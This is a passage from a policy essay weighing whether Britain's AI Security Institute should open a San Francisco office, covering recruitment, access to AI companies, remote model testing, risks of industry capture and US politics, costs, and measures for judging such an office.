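AISI and Donelan both argued that an office would attract recruits who would not move to London. Geoffrey Irving's departure is the best evidence for this. In *Reflections on AISI* he called the job his favourite to date, but he moved back to the Bay Area. With an office there, AISI could have offered him a way to stay, though he might have left anyway to start his own research organisation.

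AISI's growth is the main argument against opening an office abroad to recruit staff. It increased its technical staff from about 30 to more than 100 after announcing the office, and a minister told MPs in July 2025 that it drew talent from the best AI laboratories in the world, according to Hansard. An institute in a country with fewer AI researchers than Britain, or stricter visa rules, would have a stronger case for hiring abroad. Before opening an office, it should ask the candidates who turned it down whether location was the reason.

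Donelan's argument about contact with companies is plausible, because people share more over lunch than on a scheduled call. But Anthropic's staff and government testers were in touch daily at critical times in 2025, when AISI had no known office nearby. The testers needed models, documents and engineers' time from the company, and a senior person there has to agree to provide those wherever the testers are based.

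An office might also give early warning of new AI capabilities. The closest published argument comes from Denmark's technology ambassador, who says that shorter gaps between breakthroughs make it more important to send local insights home. Nobody appears to have made this case for AISI in detail, so applying it to an institute is an inference. A researcher in San Francisco might hear months before a launch that a company's new model was surprisingly good at hacking, and staff in London could start building harder tests. But much of what people hear in a city full of AI companies is rumour, and the most useful information is usually confidential. An institute that collected secrets from companies' employees could lose the trust that its official access depends on.

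Two further arguments for an office are also inferences. San Francisco is eight hours behind London, so teams in the two cities could hand work to each other and use more hours of a short testing period. An institute could get some of this benefit by paying for a night shift in the week before a launch. A local team could also study model weights at a company's premises, if companies ever allow it. This could become the best reason for an office, but AISI could first try it for less money at Google DeepMind in London.

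### The case against

AISI's results suggest that remote testing works well enough for most of what it does, though AISI has not publicly given this as a reason for staying in London. A model reached through a programming interface behaves the same wherever the testers are. AISI had no known office near OpenAI when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch. Remote testing is less useful for studying how a company trains and monitors its models, because a tester may need to sit with the engineers. Several long visits a year could cover much of this work.

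Donelan herself said that several companies had bases in Britain, which is another argument against opening an office abroad. But a company's London office may employ mostly sales and policy staff, who can't explain why a safeguard failed, so she was right that headquarters can offer more. The argument doesn't apply to an institute in a capital with no AI companies.

In 2024 Labour seems to have been worried about cost and to have wanted to look different from its predecessors. The cost argument is weaker than it looks for an institute of AISI's size, but strong for a small one. South Korea planned an institute of about 30 people, so putting ten of them in California would take a third of the staff. An overseas office also takes up managers' time. Someone at home has to hire for a team eight time zones away, set its priorities and read its reports, and this is often the same person who is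 already setting up the institute.

Capture by industry is a more serious worry. Critics such as Heidy Khlaaf have warned about industry's influence on AISI in general, but the claim that an office would increase it is an inference. Staff in San Francisco would share friends, schools and career prospects with the people whose products they test, and their next employer would probably be nearby. Staff in London face a milder version of the same pressure. An institute can reduce the pressure on staff abroad by rotating them home and having staff in London approve every result. But the office would exist largely to hire people who are unwilling to move, so rotation would not work for many of them.

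An office would also be exposed to American politics. Analysts at RUSI had already warned about the US government's control over American AI companies, and that government could also restrict a foreign testing team or refuse visas to its staff. If the recruitment plan worked, most of the staff would be American and might feel torn in a dispute between the two governments. A small office would do little damage to AISI's standing as the honest broker that Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe, but a laboratory full of American staff might do more.

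Britain's experience so far supports the objections to opening an office abroad. They would be weaker if AISI were failing to recruit, or if a company offered access only on its own premises.

### What the 2026 dispute adds

The access dispute of September 2026 was a fairly good test of what an office could have done. Anthropic, which has its headquarters in San Francisco, released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access to it. A British team there might have learned of the decision a few weeks earlier, and ministers could have begun lobbying in August. That would have helped somewhat, because the British public learned about the problem only after the launch.

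But the team could not have changed the White House's request by itself. Even if the companies' engineers had been on excellent terms with AISI's staff, they might still have had to wait for Washington.

Some American limits also depended on nationality, as when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for US organisations. AISI is part of the British government, and opening an office near Anthropic or hiring Americans would not have made it a US organisation. Moving British staff to California might not have helped either, because American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country.

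For this problem, an attaché in Washington would have been more useful than ten researchers in San Francisco. A tester lent to CAISI under the two countries' 2025 agreement on staff exchanges might have been too. The tester would learn how the American review worked and could argue for AISI to see the model at the same time. But American rules might stop the tester from telling colleagues in London what the review had found, and the NSA now has more say than CAISI over which models need review.

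An office could still be useful despite the dispute. Nearby staff might have helped to repair relations with Anthropic sooner after the July incident in AISI's cyber tests. This is speculation, and the two organisations were cooperating publicly again by late October without nearby staff.

A government that wants to be near both the companies and the people who can overrule them should therefore begin with regular visits to San Francisco and an attaché in each city. Two attachés at £250,000 each, plus 20 trips, would cost about £580,000 a year, less than a fifth of the cost of the San Francisco team at market salaries. A small research team makes sense later if the attaché can name several strong candidates who will not move, or a company that has agreed to give access on its premises.

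### When to keep or close an office

Ministers should decide how to judge an office before it opens, because afterwards its staff will have a natural interest in showing that it works. Denmark's count of cables is easy to collect and easy to exceed. An AI safety institute needs measures that it could fail:

- How many of the technical recruits had turned down a job at headquarters because of its location? If fewer than half had, the institute is paying San Francisco prices for people it could have hired at home.
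- Did companies near the office give earlier or deeper access than before, while companies elsewhere did not? Google DeepMind would be a useful comparison for AISI.
- How often did the office report something important before headquarters heard it another way? Staff should date each warning when they send it, and someone at headquarters should later check whether it was true.
- How many staff left within two years for a company whose models they had tested?
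- Did reports written in the office become milder than reports on similar models from headquarters? A reviewer who doesn't know where each report came from could compare them.
- What did each useful result cost, including the time of managers at home?

Eighteen months is long enough to hire a team and see how it works during several model launches. A short lease and fixed-term contracts would let ministers close the office at that point without great expense. They should close it sooner if the research director's post stays empty for six months, or if the host government stops staff from testing the models they came to test.

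A good early warning or one exceptional recruit could justify keeping an office that did poorly on the other measures. Friendly relations with companies should not be enough, because an attaché can maintain those for much less money. If ministers close the office or decide not to open it, they should say so as publicly as they announced the plan.
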